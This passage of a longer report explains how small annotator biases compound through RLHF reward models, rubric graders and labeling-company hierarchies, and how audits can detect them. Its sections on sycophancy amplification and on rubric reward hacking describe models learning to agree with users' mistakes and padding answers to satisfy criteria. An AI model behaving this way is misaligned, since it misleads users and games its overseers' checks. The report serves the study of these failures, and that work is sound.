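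Bai and colleagues also trained separate reward models on two halves of their data, so they could use one to check a chatbot trained with the other. The two models' scores began to diverge once training had gone far enough, which helped reveal when the chatbot was exploiting quirks of a single reward model. But the same pool of workers had labeled both halves. If those workers all favored replies with convincing links, both reward models would probably give such replies higher scores.

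### From a slight preference to a strong tendency

Answer length shows how a small preference in labels can grow. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines about 19,600 human-labeled comparisons of answers to questions, in which annotators preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Some of that preference may be justified, since a longer answer can contain more information.

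Suppose length were the only difference a reward model could learn from these labels. In the standard formula, a 55.7% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of just 0.23 between long and short answers. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. If training finds the best possible trade-off, then

new odds of a long answer = old odds × e^(gap / c)

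where c is the strength of the penalty. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 as their standard setting and 0.12 as a stronger one. The table applies the formula to the gap of 0.23.

| Long answers before training | After, with c = 0.5 | With c = 0.12 | With c = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 87% | more than 99% |
| 10% | 15% | 43% | 97% |
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 76% |

Real training stops short of this ideal, and real answers differ in more than length. The calculation still shows that a near-even split in the labels can produce a strongly biased model. If a vendor's team chose "try honey" over "see a doctor" in 56% of comparisons, the chatbot could end up recommending honey nearly every time. The same process also turns a slight preference for correct answers into a strong one, which is why RLHF works.

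In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's scores depended heavily on answer length. Among eight answers to the same question, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72. The model had learned little from most comparisons, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. A small model can easily detect length but may lack the knowledge to recognize a correct answer.

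After training with this reward model, the language model's answers averaged 230 tokens (word fragments), up from 100. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. That figure is rough because few answers from the two stages had similar lengths. With the stronger penalty, answers averaged 120 tokens, and 15% of the gain remained.

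The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers by how close they came to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. These judges may favor long answers, so the result is weak evidence about what people would prefer.

### Evidence for and against amplification

Stiennon and colleagues' reward model was also more biased toward longer summaries than people were. When annotators edited summaries to improve them, the reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and other people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the figures were 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. But length explained only part of the gains from RLHF. After the researchers controlled for length, people still preferred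 the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, about five percentage points less than without the control.

In tests, light training against an earlier reward model improved the summaries, but people liked them less when training continued, even though the reward model still predicted a high preference for them. These failures came at least partly from the reward model's mistakes, so even perfect labels would not guarantee a good result. Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week, partly because fresh labels on new outputs can correct such mistakes. Those labels would not correct a bias that the annotators still held.

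Changing the labels can sometimes prevent amplification. Singhal and colleagues balanced a set of technical questions so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The trained model's answers then fell from 203 tokens to 148, and AI judges preferred them to answers from ordinary RLHF. Balancing failed on the other two datasets. On the human-labeled dataset, the reward model became barely better than guessing, and on the one with machine-generated preferences, scores still followed length closely.

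In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that light optimization makes a model more sycophantic, or more likely to agree with a user who is wrong, if its reward model scores agreement above correction on average. The effect is weak if the original model almost never agrees with the user's mistake, as in the last row of the table above.

To measure how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it, the researchers wrote questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then generated several new replies per question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on the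 questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

Optimization therefore pushed behavior toward whatever the reward model favored, which in most cases was the truth. A model that had gone through full RLHF was still more sycophantic overall than the version before it. Shapira and colleagues did not measure the preferences of the people whose labels trained these reward models. They derived the link between labels and rewards mathematically, assuming unlimited data.

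They also suggest that the bias will be strongest when the same person writes a prompt and judges the replies, since that person may hold the misconception in it. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages, while most of the comparisons for InstructGPT's reward model used customers' prompts. Nobody seems to have tested whether this difference affected the two companies' models.

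Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, but also sounded more confident and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem.

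Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, so the developer also has to examine what the newly trained model writes. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded. A labeling company's client therefore cannot confirm a repair to the chain just by checking the new labels.

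### Expert rubrics and AI graders

By 2025, developers were also using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. For the case of the child with a fever and a stiff neck, an expert might write "tells the parent to seek urgent care", and an AI grader would check each answer against that criterion. In HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, physicians wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1 applied them. Developers can also use a grader's verdicts as rewards in training, in place of a reward model's scores. Like a guideline in a prompt, a rubric reaches the grader without passing through trainers or team leads.

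Several projects have compared graders with experts. *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on building medical language models, tested Google's Gemma-4-31B on 29,511 HealthBench judgments, each also made by two to five physicians. Other comparisons cover professional reasoning (*PRBench*, 2025), research reports (*ResearchRubrics*, 2025) and financial reports (*FinResearchBench II*, 2026). In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of economically valuable work, experts instead compared whole pieces of work without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour, and OpenAI trained a model to imitate the experts' choices.

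| Test and measure | Grader with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, macro F1 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| PRBench, kappa (GPT-4.1 as grader) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| FinResearchBench II, agreement | 85% | 81% |
| GDPval, agreement | 66% | 71% |
| ResearchRubrics, macro F1 | 0.72–0.76 | 12–17 points higher at best |

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The rows cannot be used to rank the tests because they use different measures and tasks, but in the first three the grader matched experts at least as well as experts matched one another. This helps developers who cannot afford to pay experts for every judgment, but the grader's errors may still be more harmful than the experts'. Disagreements among several experts may partly cancel out, while a single grader can err in the same direction on thousands of answers.

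*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that its three AI judges were systematically stricter than human experts about whether an answer met a criterion, probably because the judges and experts treated partly met criteria differently. On overall preferences, the best judge matched the experts' majority 75.3% of the time, while a vote among all three judges matched it 69.2%. The sample had just 100 items, so the gap could be due to chance, but there was no sign that voting helped.

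Changing the grader can also change the score. *MeditronFO* compared Gemma's HealthBench grades for an OpenAI model with the scores OpenAI published using GPT-4.1. Gemma's were 6.9 points higher on the full test, 11.6 points higher on its hardest part, and 6.4 points lower on a part built from criteria that physicians agreed on. No single adjustment could correct all three differences. A company that switched graders between two versions of its chatbot could mistake the resulting change in score for progress.

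Some projects review their rubrics by checking whether AI judges agree on them. *FinResearchBench II* kept criteria on which three models gave the same verdict, after testing this rule against three experienced financial analysts. The models disagreed on 616 of the 4,052 items in that test. The analysts also disagreed on 371 of these, which supports the rule, but they were unanimous on the other 245. Selecting criteria by model agreement may therefore discard some that experts can apply without difficulty.

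*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people. The judges may have settled on a shared reading that differed from the expert's. The paper also cites work by Chen and colleagues, who improved the match with human labels by dropping criteria on which judges disagreed, so agreement can be a useful filter in some cases. Rerunning the same grader is a weaker check. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's judgments agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs, but a grader can repeat a mistake just as consistently.

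Training on rubrics can amplify what the rubric writers happened to emphasize. In the rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were correct or that something was absent. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and made more incorrect claims. These correlations do not prove that the rubrics' emphasis caused the errors, but the mechanism is plausible. A chatbot could satisfy "mentions when to see a doctor" by adding a sentence about it to every answer, including answers that give incorrect advice.

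### What the documents leave out

The three RLHF papers describe the researchers' work in some detail but include little about the people between the researchers and the annotators. OpenAI hired partly through labeling companies, and neither of its papers explains whether those companies' trainers or team leads also taught the task. An annotator who took a question to a team lead instead of the researchers' chat room would have been one more step removed from the people who wrote the instructions.

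The record of guideline versions is also incomplete. Ouyang and colleagues changed their instructions as the project went on. They told annotators to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The paper explains this change and prints excerpts from the final instructions, but it does not show which version applied to each training label, so outsiders cannot distinguish deliberate revisions from guideline drift.

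Stiennon and colleagues hired and dismissed annotators during their project, and Bai and colleagues write that their pool of workers changed and probably improved. Neither paper reports how many people left or whether newcomers labeled differently from those who stayed. These figures could show whether newcomers picked up habits from the annotators already there.

The agreement figures also cover the whole chain from researcher to annotator, with no separate results for vendors, trainers or reviewers. An agreement rate of 77% could result from many small misunderstandings at every tier or from one badly trained team. Retraining everyone might help in the first case but would waste most of the effort in the second.

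The published rubric comparisons test whether graders and experts apply a written criterion the same way. They do not test whether the criterion captures what its author meant, or whether the rubric is complete. If no physician wrote a criterion about delayed care, the grader and the experts could agree on every item, and a chatbot that recommended honey for a stiff neck could still get full marks.

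## Reports from labeling companies and their workers

Journalists, unions and academic fieldworkers have used leaked documents, interviews and surveys to describe some of the people whom the RLHF papers leave out. Such evidence can show that a practice exists. For example, a vendor's internal rule for reviewers shows that staff were given the rule, but not how many reviewers follow it, whether other vendors have a similar one, or how it changes the labels.

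Workers who talk to outsiders may also differ from those who don't. Some have lost their jobs or want better pay, while others stay silent because of confidentiality agreements or fear of their employer. Fortune (2025) reported that a task lead on Google projects said his employer, GlobalLogic, introduced a "social spaces" policy after he circulated a union survey about pay.

Below, a point is "documented" if a written record, a company's statement or a researcher's own observation supports it. It is "alleged" if it rests only on what workers or a union say, and "inferred" if nobody has reported it but it follows plausibly from other evidence.

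### Reviewers who look for AI use

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the news site 404 Media, reports that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the chatbot's replies. Leaked documents show that the contractors are training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

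A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) described another tier of contractors, who review other contractors' work and look for signs that a chatbot wrote it. A contractor who copies a chatbot's answer passes off a model's judgment as a person's. Experiments have shown that a model's suggestions can strongly affect labels.

Reviewers, who check the evaluators' work, may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation. They may not use detection tools such as GPTZero either, on the grounds that these are unreliable. They look instead for signs such as repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and very fast work, and should judge the overall pattern rather than one clue. They must not tell evaluators why they suspect AI.

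| Point | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers may not use AI or detection tools | Documented | Leaked document; all three contractors confirmed the ban on AI |
| Reviewers may not explain their suspicions to evaluators | Documented | Leaked document |
| Contractors lose work for using AI | Documented | Two contractors, a termination letter and a company statement |
| Contractors use AI "all the time" | Alleged | One contractor |
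| Workers post examples on Slack and ask "Is this AI?" | Alleged | One contractor, who said the answer is usually yes |
| A mistaken clue could spread through these exchanges | Inferred | No reported case |

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI. Mercor replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse. It said it immediately removes anyone from a project once it confirms that they used AI for a task. Using such tools does not contradict the leaked rule, which applies to individual reviewers. Mercor did not say in its statement how it confirms suspicions or how often they are wrong.

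An earlier leak suggests that the problem is not limited to OpenAI's contractors. In 2023 and 2024, contributors flooded a Scale AI project for Google with gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated text, according to internal documents that *Inc.* obtained and Futurism summarized. Scale AI had meant to staff that project with experts.

### How a mistaken clue could spread

Withholding feedback makes sense for security. A contractor who pastes in chatbot answers and learns that em dashes gave them away will delete the dashes next time. But an honest contractor who gets no explanation can't point out that they have always written that way, so the reviewer never learns of the mistake.

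Suppose contractors submit 1,000 critiques, 50 of which were secretly written with a chatbot. A new reviewer posts a critique full of em dashes and asks whether it is AI. A colleague correctly answers yes, and several people reading the channel conclude that em dashes prove a critique is AI. If 60% of the chatbot critiques and 10% of the human ones are full of em dashes, this rule flags 30 chatbot critiques and 95 human ones, so about three-quarters of the accusations are false.

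The answers on Slack would do little to correct this rule. Workers presumably post only examples that already look suspicious, so "yes" may be right for most of those while the same clue fails on ordinary work. The colleague who answers usually can't tell any better than the reviewer who asks. A newcomer who reads old posts learns from other people's verdicts, much like a participant in a transmission chain, and may repeat the em-dash rule when someone else asks. Unless somebody independently checks each case, every dismissal will seem to confirm the rule.

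If people with formal training in writing use more em dashes, the rule would also remove more of them, and the project would lose their judgment. The remaining ratings would not show why the group of annotators had changed.

The instruction to judge the overall pattern is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, and it may work. A vendor can also train reviewers without revealing its clues to evaluators, for example by testing reviewers on texts whose origin the vendor knows.

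Some contractors may spoil labels on purpose. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating responses, and a simple calculation supports this view. If honest annotators choose the better answer 75% of the time and 4% of labels come from people who choose at random, overall accuracy falls to 74%. If those people instead pick the answer they think is worse, it falls to 73%. A misreading that a trainer passes on to a whole team could do far more damage, even if everyone acted in good faith.

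### A union's survey of training and metrics

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) is a report by the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

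| Topic | Answers |
|---|---|
| Metrics for staying in good standing | 14% completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear, 36% very unclear |
| Training | 15% highly effective, 49% moderately effective, 36% not effective |
| Tasks without adequate training | 20% several times a day, 26% several times a week, 37% at least once a month, 13% never |

The summary says of the last row that 87% of workers "regularly" receive tasks they lack training for. That figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". Only 46% reported this happening every week, which is closer to what most readers would take "regularly" to mean. The listed answers also add up to only 96%. Elsewhere, the survey report describes 31% as "nearly a quarter", so it is safer to rely on the detailed figures than on the summary.

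The sample probably contains too many dissatisfied workers. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. A random sample of 160 people would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, but this sample was not random. If workers who found their metrics very unclear were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only 16% of the workforce, not the 36% in the sample.

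The union also has an interest in the results, because its case is stronger if poor conditions lead to poor labels. In its press release, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), its president called on data workers to join. In a letter on the Alphabet Workers Union's website, raters argue that fixing pay, benefits and job security at GlobalLogic is essential for high-quality work. The respondents' answers may still be true, but the survey did not compare any labels with an outside standard, so it cannot confirm that poor conditions lead to poor labels.

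In the interviews and written comments, workers describe how unclear rules affect their work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas alleged that raters got almost no training but had to reach 97% accuracy, using documents that did not cover the variety of AI answers they rated. A Telus worker alleged that the company scored raters on quality control tasks every week but trained them only on ordinary cases. Raters in this position have a strong reason to work out the missing rules from their scores or to ask a colleague. If the person who set the scores has misread the guideline, the raters will learn that misreading. This is an inference, but it is consistent with how observers adapted to a known assessor.

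A former worker at Outlier, another platform, described how a bad correction can survive an appeal process. The worker was an expert in business, and a reviewer without that expertise marked down one of their answers. The worker said managers often preferred not to handle appeals because of the work involved, and advised people to raise their average by completing more good tasks. This may repair the person's score, but the reviewer never learns about the mistake and can repeat it with the next annotator.

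Several workers also said they never found out why their work was rejected. OpenAI's contractors have a security reason for withholding explanations, but that reason does not apply to ordinary mistakes about a guideline.

Time limits may weaken the guideline's influence too. Of the 69% of respondents whose jobs had estimated times for each task, more than half thought these were often too short for accurate work. A worker with five minutes to check an answer has little time to reread the instructions, and asking a colleague may be quicker. In the correction formula, this would lower the weight of the authors' own material. Staff turnover may also add links to the chain. Respondents had spent a median of one year with their current employer, and only 21% had stayed more than three years, so vendors may often need to train newcomers who never met the people who learned the task from the client.

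### Changing instructions for Google's raters

Instructions can also change faster than workers can learn them. An AI fact-checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions often went through three or four revisions in a row. The worker guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all poor or unusable work. There is also a documented change to Google's rules for rating its Gemini chatbot.

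Google used to encourage raters to pass specialized answers to someone with the necessary expertise if they lacked it themselves. In late 2024, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Android Authority, drawing on a TechCrunch report, says Google defended collecting this feedback on the grounds that many factors besides subject knowledge go into a rating.

Google's defense is reasonable for some purposes. A person without medical training can judge whether an answer about a sick child is polite, clear and well organized. But an answer that recommends honey for the child's stiff neck could be rated highly on all three, and the reward model could learn to favor that answer unless the rater also records which parts they could not judge. Neither source includes measurements of how the change affected Gemini's ratings.

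Google made this change itself, so it was not guideline drift. But drift could follow if a team lead who learned the old rule kept telling newcomers to skip medical answers. Some labels would then be based on the old rule and others on the new one, and an analyst who did not know when the rule changed might think the raters had become careless.

How a vendor stores its instructions matters for the same reason. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarizes a *Business Insider* investigation of 85 public Google Docs that Scale AI used to manage projects, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Anyone with the link could open the files, and some were editable. There is no report that an outsider changed a rule, but a contractor trying to clarify one could have changed it without the client's approval. Google Docs keeps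 a history of edits, but someone would have to check it to notice the change.

### Settling disagreements and promoting moderators

In Search Engine Land's *An Interview With A Google Search Quality Rater* (January 2012), an anonymous rater of Google's search results described how raters settled disagreements. The rater worked for Lionbridge, a vendor, and had no contact with Google. The interviewer obtained screenshots of the rating website but never met the rater, and the account remains one person's allegation. Practices may have changed since then.

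Training was much more thorough than in many recent accounts. Applicants first answered 24 essay questions about applying the guideline to situations it did not cover. They then rated more than 140 search results and had to score at least 90% in each of four categories. New raters attended weekly two-hour webinars, and for the first four weeks they explained every rating and received comments on their explanations. By reading such explanations, a trainer can catch raters who give the right label for the wrong reason.

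The rater believed that about six people rated each item. If they disagreed, they had to exchange comments to try to agree on a rating. If they still disagreed, a moderator read the comments and chose the rating that fit best. This happened rarely, and only once to this rater, who said that other raters usually agreed once they heard the reasons. The rater found it harder to agree with beginners and with people who had not read the guideline properly, so some discussions may have led careless raters to follow the written rules.

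But Lionbridge also judged quality partly by how many items came back to a rater after a disagreement. A rater could improve that score by predicting what the others would choose. The agreement-only feedback that observers received in the 1970s had the same weakness.

As far as the rater knew, moderators were promoted from among the raters. If a vendor promotes the raters with the fewest disagreements, it may favor those who share the most common misreading. Suppose 70% of the fictional vendor's annotators think home remedies are harmless, 30% know that some should be flagged, and two annotators label each answer. An annotator with the correct reading will disagree with 70% of their partners about harmful home remedies, while one with the mistaken reading will disagree with only 30%. Most of the new moderators will therefore have the mistaken reading, and they will settle other people's disputes.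 The rater did not explain how Lionbridge chose its moderators, so this effect is inferred.

Some recent workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employers did not explain how to advance, and one said that people who had been promoted or promised raises were among the first to lose their jobs. If that is common, a vendor may lose its most experienced reviewers just as newcomers need them.

### Whose reading of the guideline wins

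Miceli and colleagues spent weeks observing annotation teams at two companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and interviewed managers at other annotation firms. When they asked what quality meant, people at both companies and the outside managers gave much the same answer, that it meant doing what the client expects. Annotators usually took questions to a superior instead of settling them with colleagues, and hardly anyone challenged the labels.

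Following the client is normally right, since the client sets the standard for accuracy. A reviewer in Buenos Aires recalled being certain of her interpretation until the client rejected the work. She concluded that she had been wrong and that the correction had put the team back on track. But clients can answer hastily. The founder of the Sofia company said that they usually obey everything clients say, which would include answers the client would have changed after more thought.

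The Sofia founder also said that when annotators' labels on the car-damage project were visibly inconsistent, the go-between who had briefed them called them into the office and worked with them for a few hours. She called these sessions "alignment meetings" and said they helped everyone understand the images in the same way. The go-between could make the team more consistent, but he did not know what product the labels were for, so he had no way to notice if the instructions failed to serve its purpose. Exam records from England suggest that such supervisors can affect their teams' accuracy, though nobody measured this in Sofia.

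In another project in Sofia, a rule changed slightly when someone repeated it. A client asked annotators to label faces in photographs by sex, age group and one of seven ethnic categories. The client's email defined a woman as someone aged 16 to 65. When the researchers asked the go-between about the task, he recalled the range as "15 to 65, I think". He was speaking in a second language, and there is no evidence that he taught the wrong range to anyone. Even if he had, nobody can reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old in a photograph.

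Strict instructions also have benefits. In Buenos Aires, a potential client asked a team to count and classify vehicles at a gas station without providing categories. The team began with five, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks while counting. Unless the annotators recounted, early and late parts of the footage were counted with different categories. To save time, each annotator counted only one category, and the quality analyst worried that nobody would be able to check the results. Several people felt uneasy without clearer guidance, and the analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value.

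The same client had given the test to other annotation companies and planned to hire the one that did best. According to Miceli and colleagues, large companies sometimes give several vendors the same dataset to label and then compare the results. These comparisons can reveal errors that arose inside one vendor.

Miceli and colleagues chose companies for their clear hierarchies, and both recruited workers from poor or vulnerable groups. Their observations therefore cannot show how often annotators elsewhere challenge a client. But the managers and computer vision specialists they interviewed confirmed that several layers of checking are common in the industry.

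The face-labeling project also shows why a supervisor should be careful about interpreting a lack of questions. The go-between thought the task was easy because nobody had asked him about it, even though the researchers doubted that anyone could judge age or ethnicity so confidently from a picture. Similarly, in the medical-advice example, a team that has never considered home remedies dangerous will have no questions about them.

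## Audits that could detect compounding errors

An audit compares a team's labels with other labels, so it can reveal only errors that the two sets do not share. Most projects compare labels from people who learned the task from the same source.

### What the common checks miss

Some newer projects use agreement between models to decide which labels people will examine, although agreement cannot reveal an error that annotators share. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of whether models can find mistakes in reasoning about audio, two language models first labeled each piece of reasoning. People then reviewed the cases where the models disagreed, but only spot-checked those where they agreed. In a set of cases where the models agreed, two reviewers matched each other on over 95% of error positions, which the paper cites as evidence that the models' agreement is reliable. Reviewers could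 still catch a mistake that both models made only if it fell within a spot check.

Gold items that leave out borderline cases won't reveal that an annotator has misread the guidelines. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using preference questions whose answers are highly certain, but these mainly catch careless workers. The timing of an audit also matters, because accuracy can fall during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that nine people in an image-labeling project passed the attention checks, but their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Chance may explain some of these cases, because the researchers picked the nine from a much larger group.

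If reviewers can see the original label, their acceptance of it is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes census staff who turned people's descriptions of their jobs into code numbers. Staff who could see a colleague's code while checking it often let errors stand, and the agency's rule of thumb was that they missed half. Suppose annotators get 20% of labels wrong and reviewers catch half of those mistakes. The reviewers accept 90% of the labels, so a client might think the annotators were 90% accurate when they were only 80% accurate.

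Lyberg concluded that the best coders should code rather than check, but managers resisted the idea. If good coders miscode 10% of items, weaker coders miscode 20%, and checkers of either kind catch half the errors, then having weaker coders check good ones leaves 5% of items wrong. The usual arrangement, with the best coders as checkers, leaves 10% wrong.

More recent figures also suggest that reviewers miss many errors. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 annotations that had passed quality assurance and judged 26% of them wrong. The recheck used a model's answers, which may have influenced the judgments. In *HOLogicBench* (2026), a reviewer who could see the original annotations of 64 model outputs gave the same overall status in 54 cases. The paper describes this as a measure of agreement, not accuracy.

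Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets and rated the quality management in 30% of them as subpar. Researchers who estimated an error rate often checked too few items to support a sound conclusion.

### Blind relabeling by the guideline's authors

To compare a team's labels with the authors' reading, the client draws a random sample of items, including ones that nobody disputed, and removes all labels and names. Two or more authors label the sample separately and settle their differences before they see anyone else's answers. The trainer, the team leads, the reviewers and some annotators also label the same items without help. In ordinary production only annotators label everything, so the client has to ask the other tiers to label the sample.

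The figures in this example are invented. Each tier labels the same 400 chatbot answers, and the numbers for leads and annotators are averages per person.

| Who labeled | Flagged | Harmful answers missed | Fine answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 80 | | |
| Trainer | 52 | 32 | 4 |
| Team leads | 50 | 36 | 6 |
| Annotators | 54 | 38 | 12 |

Most of the missed answers were already missed at the trainer's tier, so the client should start by talking to the trainer. Annotators missed more answers than their leads and also wrongly flagged more. Because they flagged more answers overall, the totals alone would look like a partial recovery. Holmes and colleagues used much the same design for exam marking.

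An audit can check whether an annotator's disagreements lean one way by counting how many are stricter than the comparison label and how many are looser. Random disagreements would split about evenly. In one audit in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), all 11 of the disagreements counted for one annotator were stricter, and a split that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 1,000 such audits. Another annotator's disagreements split five to two, which could easily be chance.

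Auditors then have to work out why each error happened. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a procedure for AI annotators in which people decide whether an error came from the written rules, the model or the reference labels, then revise the rules and test the revision on new items. In both of the paper's applications, the revisions reduced the errors they targeted, though some helped only one model. For *SANEval* (2026), which tests image generators, four experts checked 24,012 objects that an automatic pipeline had detected in images and traced each false detection to one of two stages.

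A vendor that doesn't trace errors to their causes may retrain the wrong people. When Statistics Sweden investigated wrong industry codes in its Labor Force Survey, it attributed only about 24% of them entirely to the coder. The list of codes or the coders' reference materials had caused most of the others.

Random samples contain few rare cases. If 1% of answers recommend a risky home remedy, a sample of 400 will include about four. The client can add items on topics the guideline does not mention, then give them less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

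### Anchor sets and the rescoring of old answers

An anchor set is a fixed set of items that the people who wrote the guideline have labeled and that each new group of annotators labels again. Because the items stay the same, a change in the labels cannot come from the items.

National assessments have used a similar method for decades. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of students across the United States. To check whether scores from different years mean the same thing, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) has its scorers rescore some old answers. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* records, for example, that they rescored answers from 2012 for the 2020 reading test for nine-year-olds.

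NCES's *t statistics* explains how a supervisor compares the old and new scores:

T = average change in score / standard error of that change

The standard error measures how much the average would vary by chance. If T is outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, scorers stop work until the trainer and supervisor agree on a remedy, usually a discussion of example answers or retraining. The narrow range makes real changes easier to catch but causes false alarms in about 15% of checks. A vendor that ran 20 checks on a team whose standard had not changed would stop work unnecessarily about three times.

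NCES also compares rates of exact agreement. The agreement between old and new scores should be within 8 percentage points of the agreement between scorers in the earlier year for questions with two or three possible scores, and within 10 points for questions with four to six. This check can catch changes that T misses. If new scorers raise ten scores and lower ten others by the same amount, T is zero but agreement falls. T is still needed because it changes when all the disagreements start to go in the same direction, while agreement that was already poor may hardly change.

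NCES compares new scorers with old ones, so if both shared a misreading from the first year, the comparison would show agreement. A labeling project can avoid this by comparing annotators' labels with the authors' labels, provided those include cases like the honey answer.

The choice of old items can also create the appearance of drift where there is none. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, showed that both statistics can mislead when the sample depends on the first group's scores. Suppose the first group of annotators flagged 20% of answers. A second group is equally strict, but because of random slips it flags only 70% of the answers the first group flagged and 7.5% of the rest, which still comes to 20% of all answers. To get enough examples of both kinds, the vendor builds a set in which half the answers were flagged by the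 first group. The second group flags 39% of this set, which looks like a drop of 11 points. Weighting each half by its true share of all answers restores the 20%. Donoghue and colleagues warn that even then the usual significance tests may not be reliable.

Drift in professional scoring can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarizes a 2019 journal study in which essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points. However, the summary comes from a scoring company, and the opposite shifts may have partly cancelled out.

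### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose the vendor suspects that its team lead's message about vitamins has raised the share of flagged answers from 20% to 25%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real. It also accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If annotators from before and after the message label different random answers, each group needs

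n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and risk. With 0.20 and 0.25, n is about 1,090 answers per group.

Fewer are enough if both groups label the same answers. Differences between answers then drop out, and only the labels that change matter. If b is the share that changes from "fine" to "harmful" and c is the share that changes the other way, the number of shared answers is

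n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

If 8% change one way and 3% the other, the net rise is again 5 points, and about 343 answers are enough. The advantage shrinks if annotators are less consistent. If 15% change one way and 10% the other, the net rise is still 5 points, but the vendor needs about 782 answers.

Both formulas assume that labels are independent. If they aren't, the vendor must multiply the sample size by the design effect. Suppose the correlation r between teammates' errors is 0.02 and each team labels 50 answers. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98, so the first design needs about 2,160 answers per group, spread over 44 teams. At this correlation, a team's labels provide no more information than 50 independent labels, however many answers the team labels, so each group needs at least 22 teams.

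When both groups label the same answers, r measures how much changes in labels cluster by team. If r is also 0.02 here, and each team shares its 50 answers with a counterpart in the other group, the audit needs about 679 answers instead of 343, and 14 teams per group. A vendor with only one team in each group cannot tell the effect of the message from an ordinary difference between two teams, even with 10,000 answers.

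### Separating trainers, teams and individuals

The exam records from 2003 could not show why teams differed, because nobody had assigned examiners to supervisors at random. A vendor can assign the newcomers in its next intake to trainers at random, then randomly divide each trainer's group among several team leads. All of them label the same items, and the vendor compares their labels with the authors'.

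Take six trainers with four teams each and five people per team. For every person, the vendor calculates a bias, meaning how many percentage points more or fewer answers that person flags than the authors do. It then works upward:

- Within teams, people's biases have a variance of 10.
- Among one trainer's teams, the team averages have a variance of 6. Differences between individuals alone would produce 10 / 5, or 2, so the teams themselves account for 4.
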